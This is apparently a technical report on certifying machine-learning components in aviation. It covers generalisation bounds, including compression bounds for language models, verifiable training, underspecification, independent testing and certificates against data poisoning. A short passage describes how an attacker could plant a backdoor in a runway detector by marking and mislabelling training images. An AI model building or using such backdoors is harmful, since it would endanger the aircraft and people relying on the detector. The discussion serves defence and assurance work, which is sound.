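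Rad = E[max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ)],

and with probability at least 1 − δ

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Rad + 3√[ln(2/δ) / 2n].

A class that can't fit noise has a complexity near 0, and a class that fits it perfectly has a complexity of 1.

In 2017, Zhang and others trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two large collections of labelled photographs, after replacing the labels with random ones. The networks could memorise an entire data set, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. The Rademacher complexity of such networks is close to 1, so the error bound based on it is vacuous.

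CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a network that has fitted random labels makes no training errors but has a 90% risk on new examples with random labels. Any margin that depends only on the class of networks and the images has to cover this case, so it must be at least 90 percentage points even when the labels are correct and the network performs well.

Algorithmic stability shifts attention from the class of models to the training procedure. A procedure is uniformly stable with constant β if replacing any single training example changes the resulting model's loss on any example by at most β. For a loss between 0 and 1, it follows that with probability at least 1 − δ

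R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + β + (2nβ + 1)√[ln(1/δ) / 2n].

With β = 1/n and 10,000 examples, the margin at 99% confidence is 4.6 points, however many models the class contains. Some simple methods that penalise large parameters have a β of this order.

The bound is much worse for a deep network that can memorise its training data. Suppose we replace a training photograph labelled "cat" with the same photograph labelled "ship". A memorising network then classifies it as "ship", and its loss on the original example rises from 0 to 1. So β is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Training on correctly labelled data doesn't lower β, which depends only on the algorithm because it is a worst case over all data sets, including randomly labelled ones.

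MLEAP's classification, which comes from the first joint report by EASA and Daedalean, sorts bounds by whether they depend on the data and on the training algorithm. It has no class for stability, but the same two questions apply:

| Source of the bound | What replaces the count of models | Depends on data | Depends on algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VC dimension | Number of labellings the class can produce | No | No |
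| Rademacher complexity | Fit to random labels on the actual inputs | Yes | No |
| Uniform stability | Effect of replacing one example | No | Yes |
| PAC-Bayes | Divergence of the posterior from the prior | Yes | Yes |

### PAC-Bayes

A PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") bound applies to a probability distribution over models. Developers fix one distribution, the prior P, before they see the training examples. After training they choose another, the posterior Q, which might be the trained parameters with random noise added. A stochastic network draws new parameters from Q each time it makes a prediction.

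For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of *n* training examples, every posterior Q satisfies

E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[R̂(h)] + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n].

E_Q is the average over models drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) under Q, and it grows as Q concentrates on models to which P gave little probability. The prior P doesn't have to express anyone's beliefs. The bound holds for any P that doesn't depend on the training examples, though a poor choice makes it looser.

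If P gives equal probability to every model in a finite class and Q selects one of them, the divergence is ln|H|, and the bound is nearly the same as the simplest one. Noise lowers the divergence. If P and Q are normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, centred on the initial and the trained parameters, the divergence is the sum of the squared changes in the parameters, divided by 2σ². When each of a million parameters moves by 0.1, the divergence is 2 million for a network that tolerates noise of only σ = 0.05, and 20,000 for one that tolerates σ = 0.5.

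With a divergence of 5,000, a stochastic network that averages 3% error on 60,000 training examples would have a risk of at most 23.4% at 95% confidence. A sharper version of the theorem, which compares the two error rates by KL divergence rather than subtraction, would lower the bound to 15.4%. A network has to move much further from the prior to memorise random labels, so its PAC-Bayes bound would be looser.

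In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy showed that such bounds could work for real networks by finding the posterior that minimised the bound. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) describes their result as non-vacuous for a stochastic three-layer network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The result doesn't cover the ordinary network with fixed parameters that a developer normally installs. Biggs and Guedj later obtained bounds for fixed networks on MNIST, but only for a special type of network with one hidden layer.

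### The limits of uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter showed in 2019 that uniform convergence can fail even when the class is restricted to the models that training actually returns on realistic data. Suppose each input contains a weak signal, which determines the label, and a lot of random noise. A classifier trained on these inputs learns the signal and a trace of the noise in each training example. New examples have unrelated noise, so the trace does little harm and the risk is close to 0.

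Suppose we reverse the noise in every training example but leave the signal alone. If the noise is symmetric, the reversed set was just as likely to be drawn as the original. Yet the classifier gets almost all of it wrong, because the trace of the original noise now pushes every prediction toward the wrong label. A two-sided uniform bound must also hold for the reversed set, where the classifier's average loss is near 1 while its risk is near 0. The margin must therefore be near 1, even though every classifier that training returns has low risk.

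This is a constructed case, so useful bounds may still exist for other problems. But it shows that a vacuous bound isn't evidence of a bad model.

### Compression and language models

A developer can also measure a model by the length of its shortest known description. Suppose each possible model has a codeword of L(h) bits and no codeword is the beginning of another. The values 2^(−L(h)) then add up to at most 1 and can serve as a prior. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, state the resulting bound for a loss between 0 and Δ:

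R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ√[(L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

The earlier margin of 3.3 is for a network with a million 32-bit parameters, trained on a million examples. If developers could compress the same network to 10 kilobytes without raising its training error, the margin would fall to about 0.17, or 17 percentage points.

Lotfi and others used compression to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. One of their bounds covers a version of LLaMA2 compressed to two bits per parameter. Than and Phan point out that such a guarantee may not hold for the original model, since compression changes its outputs.

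Language models raise two further difficulties. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, and this has no upper limit. Neighbouring tokens are also far from independent. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, smooth the model's predictions to cap the loss, and use an inequality for martingales, which doesn't require independence. It compares the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding tokens. In the simplified form that Qiu and colleagues use, the margin is

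C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C,

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, Σ reflects how much the loss varies, and C is roughly L(h) ln 2 divided by the number of training tokens.

Models that use training compute most efficiently are trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. If each parameter takes 4 bits and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, C is 0.14 and the margin is about 2.0 even with Σ left out. The model's typical probability for the correct token could then be 7.6 times lower than in training. At 1 bit per parameter, the margin falls to about 0.64, or a factor of 1.9.

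Qiu and colleagues get close to 1 bit per parameter by encoding how a model learned instead of its final parameters:

1. A "student" model proposes batches of training text by sampling from its own predictions.
2. A "teacher" model, trained on real text, selects one of the proposals in such a way that the selected batch is distributed like the teacher's own output.
3. The code records only which proposal the teacher selected, and the student trains on it.
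4. The two models repeat this until training ends.

Anyone with the starting student, the random seed and the recorded selections can reproduce the final student exactly. The selections take few bits to record because the student and teacher stay similar. Finding the selections would take too long to be practical for large batches, but the bound requires only that a short code exists.

For models of up to about a billion parameters, the resulting bounds are tighter than those for 4-bit compression, even on the generous assumption that 4-bit compression does no damage. They also improve as the models grow. But they apply directly to the student but not to the teacher that trained on real text, so a company that wanted to rely on the guarantee would have to deploy the student.

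A bound can avoid being vacuous and still be nearly useless. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the parameter count with a count of active features from a dictionary. Its results are in bits per token, and a bound counts as non-vacuous if it is below the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary:

| Model | Calibration sample | Measured loss | Bound | Uniform guessing |
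| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

On the larger sample, GPT-2 Small typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 165. The bound guarantees only about 1 in 29,000, compared with 1 in 50,000 for uniform guessing.

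Guarantees can be much tighter when developers keep the model fixed and choose only the prompt, the instruction that precedes each input. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰ prompts of ten tokens, so ln|H| is only 108. With 1,000 labelled examples, the simplest bound gives a margin of 24 points at 95% confidence. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) tightens such bounds with priors that favour plausible prompts. If the prior gave the chosen prompt a probability of e⁻³⁰ instead of e⁻¹⁰⁸, the margin would be 13 points. The guarantee would cover only one fixed model with one prompt on one task. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends work on useful bounds to models trained on problems whose answers a program can check.

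### Recent bounds for image classifiers

Image classifiers allow a simpler comparison because their loss is an error rate. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports a certified error bound of 8.78% for a convolutional network with 4.2 million parameters, trained on the 60,000 MNIST training images. The network's measured error on 10,000 other images was 0.82%. A classical PAC-Bayes bound for the same network was 946.8%.

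This would be a striking improvement, but it depends on a new theorem in a preprint from October 2026. The paper describes the certificate as completely decoupled from the number of parameters. Training the network on random labels would be a good check. A network of this size can probably memorise them, but its risk on new random labels would be 90%, so a sound certificate would have to rise to at least 90%.

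In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) tighten the final step, which converts the divergence to an error rate, and train networks to minimise the certificate. They claim the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10. However, Than and Phan list a 2023 bound for stochastic convolutional networks of up to 20 layers on the same data.

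Another approach keeps the network that developers want to use and bounds its error through a simpler surrogate model. Whenever the network is wrong, either the surrogate is also wrong or the two disagree, so the network's risk is at most the surrogate's risk plus the probability of disagreement. If a bound limits the surrogate's risk to 5% and fresh examples limit the probability of disagreement to 1%, the network's risk is at most 6%. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) develops bounds from such certifiable surrogates. The method works well only if the surrogate is simple enough to certify and very close to the network, and for a complex task these requirements conflict.

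### What MLEAP found

The MLEAP researchers calculated several bounds for small networks that classify images of clothing, then for their aviation tasks. The bounds on the gap between error on training data and error on new data were precise for moderately sized networks, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. The bounds also behaved differently across architectures, so the researchers could not draw general conclusions from any single method.

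They warn developers in particular about norm-based measures, which estimate a network's complexity from the size of its parameters. One such measure is the product of 4‖W‖² over all the layers, divided by a squared margin between the classes, where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of a layer's squared parameters. In a ten-layer network with ‖W‖ equal to 3 in each layer, the product is 3.7 × 10¹⁵ before the division.

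A large bound could still help compare networks if it were larger for those that generalise badly. But EASA's MLEAP report notes, in its list of common misunderstandings, that some norm-based measures correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who chose the network with the lowest value would tend to get one that generalises worse.

The report cites a comparison by Jiang and others of how well more than 40 measures tracked generalisation across over 10,000 convolutional networks. Several measures failed surprisingly. Kaindl and Kramer draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same comparison. Measures of "sharpness", which reflect how much a network's training loss rises when its parameters change slightly, tracked generalisation best. This fits the PAC-Bayes calculation, in which tolerance of noise reduces the divergence.

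### The argument for using bounds in certification

Kaindl and Kramer propose that engineers feed the bound for a learned component into the hazard analysis of the whole system. If the bound is too high, developers add training data and repeat the process. The argument needs five premises:

- The safety requirement limits the probability of a hazard.
- Analysts know how the component's errors contribute to that hazard.
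- The training examples are independent draws from the operating distribution.
- The bound covers the model that enters service.
- The bound is low enough to meet the requirement.

Aviation and rail set probabilities for hazards. For conventional software, though, standards such as ISO 26262 for cars rely on a rigorous process and don't require an explicit probability of error. Kaindl and Kramer accept that they demand more of learned components than engineers do of ordinary code. That seems reasonable, since reviewers can't read the learned rules.

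Whether an error creates a hazard depends on the system. A runway detector may miss the runway in one frame without consequence, because the tracking software can use the earlier frames. The bound therefore has to apply to whole approaches rather than individual images.

Adding extra rare cases to the training data conflicts with the assumption of independent sampling, and Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that their own loop may break the assumption in this way. According to Cima and colleagues, any guarantee on unseen data also requires checking that live inputs fit the expected distribution.

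Developers can satisfy the premise about the deployed model by installing the exact model that the bound covers. This is realistic for a compressed network, since onboard computers often need one anyway. A stochastic network is harder to accept because it could find the runway in an image on one attempt and miss it on the next, which makes faults difficult to reproduce.

The size of the bound is the main obstacle. Suppose a runway detector makes no errors on its training approaches. A model with a risk above ε has at most a probability of e^(−nε) of getting *n* independent approaches right, so the union bound gives a favourable limit without the square root:

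R(h) ≤ (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

Even if the detector compresses to 10 kilobytes, proving a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence would take about 555 million approaches. The confidence level has little effect on this number. Allowing the guarantee to fail for only one training set in a billion, instead of one in a hundred, raises ln(1/δ) from 4.6 to 20.7, while the detector's description contributes more than 55,000.

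The visual inspection task in MLEAP requires only 95% accuracy, but would still need about 1.1 million examples under the same formula. The argument is therefore sound in form and could support certification of small models with modest targets, but current bounds are too loose by several orders of magnitude for deep networks that must meet aviation's stricter requirements.

### Why not simply test the model?

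A held-out test usually gives a much tighter bound. The MNIST network with a certificate of 8.78% made 82 errors on its 10,000 test images. Because those images were not used to choose the network, the simplest bound applies with |H| equal to 1 and shows that the risk is at most 2.0% at 95% confidence.

Generalisation bounds let developers train on all their data, whereas a test requires holding some back. This advantage matters most when data are scarce, but the bounds are also weakest then. The runway data come from 64 flights. Even if developers used all of them to choose between two fixed detectors, and each flight contributed one independent approach, the margin would be 17 percentage points at 95% confidence. Some of the tighter methods also need fresh data. For example, a bound through a stand-in requires measuring how much the two models disagree on examples that neither has used.

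Bounds are better suited to guiding design. EASA's MLEAP report recommends calculating them before training, to estimate how much data a type of model will need, and again for the trained model. Kaindl and Kramer suggest using them to choose between candidate models, which only requires the bounds to rank the models correctly. García-Pérez and colleagues make the certificate part of the training objective.

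Qiu and colleagues give an example of this kind of guidance. When they trained a language model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the bound was lowest after about one pass. Its rise after that correctly indicated that the model was starting to memorise. A validation set would have shown the memorisation more directly, but not how much information the model had absorbed from the data.

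## Guarantees about the training process

A generalisation bound applies to the model that a stated procedure returns, so it assumes that the developers really followed that procedure. Evidence about training can support three different claims:

- Accurate record: the developers trained this model with the data, code and settings that they documented.
- Repeatability: another run, with a different random seed or slightly different data, would give a model that behaves much the same.
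- Quality: the model's risk in operation is low enough for its purpose.

An accurate training record doesn't guarantee that training will give similar results with a different random seed. Suppose an auditor reruns the training of a runway detector with the documented seed, 17, and gets an identical file. With seed 18, the same code and images could still give a detector that misses runways at dusk. Repeatable training can also produce a bad model. If every label puts the runway corners five pixels too far left, every run will learn the same error. A good model may also have no training record, for example because its developers lost the log.

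### Keeping a record

Durand and colleagues list what developers need to save if they want to reproduce a model:

- the images and labels, and how they were split
- the model's architecture, settings, and initial and final parameters
- the seeds for the random number generators
- the versions of all the software, and the hardware
- the training logs and measured results

A seed sets the sequence of numbers that a random number generator produces. In the runway detector's training, these numbers determine, among other things, which images receive artificial blur, fog or sun flare. The developers protect the data by computing a hash, a short digital signature that changes if anyone edits an image or label.

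*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* describes similar records for a network that detects other aircraft, down to the graphics processors and their drivers. The network's developers say they can retrain the same model byte for byte with deterministic settings. The hardware matters because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change a sum. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two 0.4s together first and then adding 100 gives 101. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, so the order can vary, and the differences can grow over thousands of training steps.

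The aircraft detector also shows that a complete training record does not guarantee a good model. Its training was fully traceable, but it learned from only 724 images and reached an average precision of 79% on 379 test images. Its developers did not intend it for certification.

### Checking the record

A training log can be false, so a certifier may want to check it. The simplest way is to repeat the training and compare the results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes how a trusted auditor can do this despite rounding differences between processors. The auditor needs access to the training data, which a company might not want to share.

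A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem. It convinces a verifier that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the private data. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the usual ingredients:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the data and parameters without revealing them.
2. The developer rewrites the training step as equations over whole numbers.
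3. Multiplying matrices involves very long sums. The developer proves each sum in rounds, answering a random challenge in each. Every round halves the number of terms, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds.
4. For functions such as exponentials, the developer proves that every pair of input and output appears in a public table.

The verifier has little work to do, but the developer has a great deal because the proof must account for every intermediate value. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves that steps of low-rank fine-tuning were computed correctly. This method adapts a language model efficiently by training a few small matrices and leaving the rest of the model fixed. For a model with seven billion parameters, proving one step allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on an 80-gigabyte processor only because the layers are processed one at a time.

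*zkDL* (2023) and *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) use much smaller networks. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also restricts training to small additions to a fixed model.

| Work | Training step proved | Time to prove | Time to verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *zkDL* | 64 examples, 10 million parameters | Under 1 second | Not given |
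| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | 16 examples, 10 million parameters | 15 minutes | 0.13 seconds, for any number of steps |
| *VeriLoRA* | 1 example, 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 for commitments | 1.9 to 3.7 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | 2,048 tokens, model size not given | 17 to 31 seconds | 0.18 seconds for the final proof |

The times are not directly comparable, since the hardware, precision and security levels differ, but they do indicate the scale of the problem. The runway detector went through about 50,000 training steps before its developers chose the final version. At 15 minutes a step, proving them all would take about 17 months, and the detector's network is larger than the one Abbaszadeh and colleagues used.

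According to Xia and colleagues, proving a training step in *VeriLoRA* takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. For the slowest 13-billion-parameter model, the proof and commitments together take over 13 minutes. If the developer has to repeat both for every example, 10,000 examples would take one processor 93 days. Proving the full training of a large language model is far beyond these methods.

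Re-execution takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports a 220-fold reduction compared with the proof by Abbaszadeh and colleagues on a similar network. Re-execution also suits aviation better, because an applicant can show the data in confidence to the authority or an independent laboratory. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful when no outsider may see the data or when the public wants to check the result.

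Neither method establishes that the committed images are genuine or correctly labelled. A developer could also train with 1,000 seeds, keep the model that did best on a favourable test, and provide a valid proof of that one run.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead lets a developer prove how well the finished model performs. The auditor chooses a performance measure, and the developer commits to the model's parameters. The auditor reveals the test texts only after that, so the developer can't fit the model to them. The developer then proves the model's score on those texts. The computation this requires doesn't depend on how long training took.

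For a 13-billion-parameter model and a text of 512 tokens, the main operations take 131 seconds to prove. Proving them for a test of 1,000 such texts would therefore take about 36 hours. The proof would be evidence of the model's quality, but it would not show how the developer trained the model.

### Same procedure, different models

Even a perfect record of training describes only one run. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied models whose training differed only in the random seed. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the training distribution. These models may still behave differently under new conditions.

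In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in their random initial parameters. They then tested the copies on ordinary photographs, on versions artificially degraded at the highest severity, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
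| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The copies' accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images did not help predict which copies would do better on the degraded ones, since every confidence interval for the correlation included zero. A sample of 50 copies could have missed a weak correlation, but a weak correlation would be of little use for choosing a model.

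Near-identical accuracy also hid a good deal of disagreement. Two copies gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary photographs, on average.

A larger classifier pretrained on 300 million images was more accurate on every test. Its variation fell to 0.8 points on pixelated images but rose to 1.9 points on images with changed contrast. So more data and a bigger model improved average accuracy without removing the underspecification.

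These corruptions were severe, and nobody would install a classifier with 20% accuracy. In a second experiment, which is closer to practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, using different random seeds in the last stage of training. The versions performed similarly on the camera types in the training data. Their performance varied significantly more on a camera type that was not in that data, although this test had only 287 images. The same problem would arise when a fleet of aircraft gets new cameras.

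In underspecification, the training data are consistent with both a sound rule and an unsound one, and the random seed may determine which the model learns. This differs from a fault that training builds into every model. Some skin cancer classifiers, for example, relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink predicted cancer in the training data, so using it improved any model's performance in training.

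D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests for behaviour that matters in use. For a runway detector, developers could report results separately for each airport, repeat the test with a new camera, or compare the detector's outputs on pairs of images that differ only in the sun's position. Such tests can distinguish between models that score equally on the ordinary test, but only if someone has thought to test the relevant condition.

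Seed variation also affects claims that one training method is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) includes this variation in the statistical comparison of medical imaging models and finds that developers then need stronger evidence. If the ResNet-50 accuracies follow a normal distribution, one time in 20 two runs of the same method will differ by more than about 0.3 points on ordinary images, or about 6.7 points on pixelated images. When two methods are compared using a single run of each, a smaller improvement could be due to chance.

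### Changes to the training data

Repeatability also concerns the data. The first joint report by EASA and Daedalean distinguishes the robustness of a learning algorithm from that of a trained model, which concerns changes to the model's inputs. A learning algorithm is robust if small changes to its training data make little difference to the model it returns. This property is closely related to the stability used in some generalisation bounds.

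A training algorithm can be robust when the detector it produces is not, and vice versa. An algorithm that returns the same fragile detector whatever its training data is perfectly robust to changes in that data. Another algorithm might return a detector that gives every image the more common label in the training set. This detector is completely robust to changes in its input, but the algorithm is not robust to changes in its training data. If 501 training images are labelled "runway" and 500 "no runway", changing one "runway" label to "no runway" reverses the detector's answer for every image.

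Deliberate changes to training data are called poisoning. An attacker might add a small mark to some images and label them "no runway", so that the trained detector misses any runway with that mark nearby. Such a hidden trigger, or backdoor, may not appear in any test image.

### A certificate against poisoning

*Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam et al., 2025) reviews several ways to prove that limited poisoning of the training data can't change a result. One is to divide the data into separate parts, train a classifier on each, and combine their predictions by vote. The arithmetic is simple enough to apply to the runway data.

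Suppose the classifiers only have to decide whether an image contains a runway. Developers could train one on each of the 45 real training flights. Altering one image can affect only the classifier that learned from that flight. In the worst case, its vote moves from the winning answer to the other one, which reduces the lead by two. If the winner has *a* votes and the other answer has *b*, the result survives *r* altered images whenever

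a − b > 2r.

With a vote of 35 to 10, the lead is 25, and altering any 12 images cannot change the result. Replacing every image from 12 flights cannot change it either, because that still affects only 12 classifiers, and reversing the result would take at least 13.

Dividing the data reduces accuracy, because each classifier learns from about 520 images, all from a single flight, instead of 23,442. Grouping the flights into nine parts of five would give each classifier about 2,600 images, but even a unanimous vote would then withstand changes to only four parts, compared with 22 when there are 45 parts. The loss of accuracy depends on the task, and developers would have to measure it.

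The certificate guarantees that the answer is the same as it would have been without poisoning, but that answer may still be wrong. The guarantee holds only if the classifiers share no training data. The actual runway detector started from parameters that others had trained on two public image collections, ImageNet and COCO. If all 45 classifiers started from those parameters, poisoned images in either collection could affect every vote.

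Taheri and colleagues propose a different certificate, which limits how far each example may change rather than how many. The developer chooses an acceptable loss of test accuracy, such as five percentage points. The method searches for the largest change per image that keeps the accuracy loss below this limit, even if the attacker alters every image. The certificate does not cover false labels.

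To find the limit, the developer trains the model repeatedly on data with different amounts of poisoning and notes which runs end with acceptable accuracy. The developer then trains a second neural network to separate acceptable runs from unacceptable ones. A statistical bound gives, with stated confidence, the maximum probability that a new run violates the conditions for this separation. Taheri and colleagues report useful limits for several models on three collections of small images: handwritten digits, house numbers and the CIFAR-10 photographs.

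The method works with many kinds of model, but its guarantee is weaker than the vote's. A violation probability of 1% is reassuring if poisoned data sets arise at random in the same way as those the developer tried, but an attacker would look for the data sets that cause a violation.

### Do certifiers need evidence about training?

Durand and colleagues argue that only two items need to be traceable for certification: the finished model and the test set, which they call the certification data set. They regard records of training as good internal practice, but less critical for approval. Developers could build many different models from the same data, and the finished model's performance can be measured directly, much as engineers qualify hardware by testing it.

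The central premise is sound, because a performance guarantee doesn't depend on how developers made the model. But a certification team can't tell from the two items alone whether the test examples are independent of the training data. To rule out landings that appear in both the training and test data, the team needs at least a list of the training data's sources.

It also needs the list to interpret the result. Durand and colleagues deliberately train the detector on all the runways where the aircraft is expected to land. A test at those airports gives little evidence of the detector's performance on a runway that the operator adds later, and only the training record shows which runways are new to the detector.

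The argument also assumes that the test is large enough. Even if each of the nine test flights supplied one independent approach and the detector found every runway, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than 28% of runways. Showing that it meets the illustrative limit of one miss in 10,000 would take about 30,000 approaches without a miss. Xwing's cargo airline made over 400 flights a week, so it could collect these in about 75 weeks. Durand and colleagues use simulated approaches instead, so their evidence depends on the simulator.

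EASA considers an estimate of the failure probability necessary but not sufficient, as Durand and colleagues acknowledge. According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, EASA's first report with Daedalean calls for learning to be "repeatable and convergent", meaning that training settles on a stable result. The W-shaped process also requires verification of the learning stage.

A common argument for evidence about training is that tests can't reach the rarest failures, and this is true of the most severe ones. To show by testing that it meets a limit of one in a billion, the same airline would need about 144,000 years of flights without a failure.

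Training records do not necessarily provide evidence about behaviour that no test has covered. In conventional software, the trace from requirements to code provides this evidence, but a training record has no such link to behaviour. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 would have had identical records apart from the seed, and nobody could have used those records to identify the copies that performed best on pixelated images.

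Evidence about training is more convincing when it addresses particular faults. For example, a test of 30,000 ordinary approaches would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears by chance. Restricting who can alter the data and tracing each image to its source make such an attack harder, though they don't give a probability of failure.

*Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) proposes assessing the data, training process and model separately. Its example is a malware detector that must work even when attackers disguise their programs. The training data pass because a check finds no poisoned examples. The training process fails because it includes neither of two techniques for resisting such attacks. The model also fails, because it catches none of the disguised malware and the requirement is more than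 95%.

Anisetti and colleagues attribute the model's failure to the failure in its training process. This is plausible, though they don't report retraining the detector with the missing techniques to confirm it. A certifier could have rejected the detector on the model test alone, so the evidence about training was useful mainly to the developers, who had to find out what to fix.

An accurate record of the training process helps certifiers when developers update an approved model. If the developers add images from a new airport and retrain with the same code, the record lets the certifier confirm that nothing else changed, which narrows the search for new faults. But D'Amour and colleagues found that changing only the random seed can alter a model's behaviour under unfamiliar conditions, so the old model's test results can't be assumed to hold for the new one.

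## Guarantees of performance from independent testing

Developers can directly measure how often a finished model fails by running it on examples that were not used in building it. Training records give little information about this failure rate.

If the model is fixed and a tester draws *m* examples independently from the operating distribution, the model has the same probability of error on each one, its risk R. The number of errors then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *m* tosses of a biased coin. The calculation doesn't use the number of parameters or the training data, so it applies to models of any size.

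Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, compare such a test to a randomised trial of a drug. They want European regulators to make it the core of any assessment of an AI system. Their proposal requires a description of how to obtain a random example, precise enough for outsiders to agree on it, minimum performance figures that come from a risk analysis, and a test on a fresh random sample. Doms works for TÜV Austria, a certification company, so he has a commercial interest in mandatory testing.

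### The exact bound

Suppose the model makes *k* errors on *m* examples. The exact upper limit on its risk, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the value of R that solves

Σ C(m, i) Rⁱ (1 − R)^(m−i) = δ, with *i* running from 0 to *k*,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* examples from *m*. The left-hand side is the probability of *k* or fewer errors. It falls as R rises, so with any higher risk, a result this good would have had a probability below δ.

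With no errors, only one term remains:

(1 − R)^m = δ, so R = 1 − δ^(1/m) ≈ ln(1/δ)/m.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3. After *m* tests without an error, the risk is therefore at most about 3/*m*.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95% confidence means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, which would depend on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

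For the illustrative runway requirement of at most one miss in 10,000 approaches, the formula gives 29,956 independent approaches without a miss. If developers want to allow some misses, they need a longer test:

| Misses allowed | Approaches needed | Chance of passing at half the permitted rate | Chance of passing at a tenth of the permitted rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
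| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 5 | 105,100 | 57% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 169,600 | 77% | Over 99% |

A detector twice as good as required fails the shortest test more than three times in four, so an applicant needs either a detector that exceeds the requirement by a large margin or a longer test.

Developers must choose the number of allowed misses in advance. If they plan for 30,000 approaches without a miss, get one miss, and then extend the test to 47,400 approaches, a detector exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, because it gets a second opportunity to pass.

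Hoeffding's inequality also applies to a fixed model, but it gives a loose bound when errors are rare. Showing that the risk is within 0.0001 of the measured average requires ln(1/δ)/2ε² examples, or about 150 million, which is 5,000 times as many as the exact bound requires. The difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality allows for results that vary as much as tosses of a fair coin, while the results of a detector that almost never fails vary very little. The difference is smaller when errors are more frequent. For the MNIST network that made 82 errors on 10,000 images, the exact bound is about 1.0%, compared with 2.0% from Hoeffding's inequality.

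### Targets out of reach

The number of tests needed is inversely proportional to the permitted failure rate. To show that catastrophic failures occur in no more than one in a billion approaches, developers would need about three billion test approaches without a failure.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

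Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to examine whether engineers could shorten the test by correcting each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. A program failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed and on 0.08% with six removed. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing because it would so rarely cause a failure.

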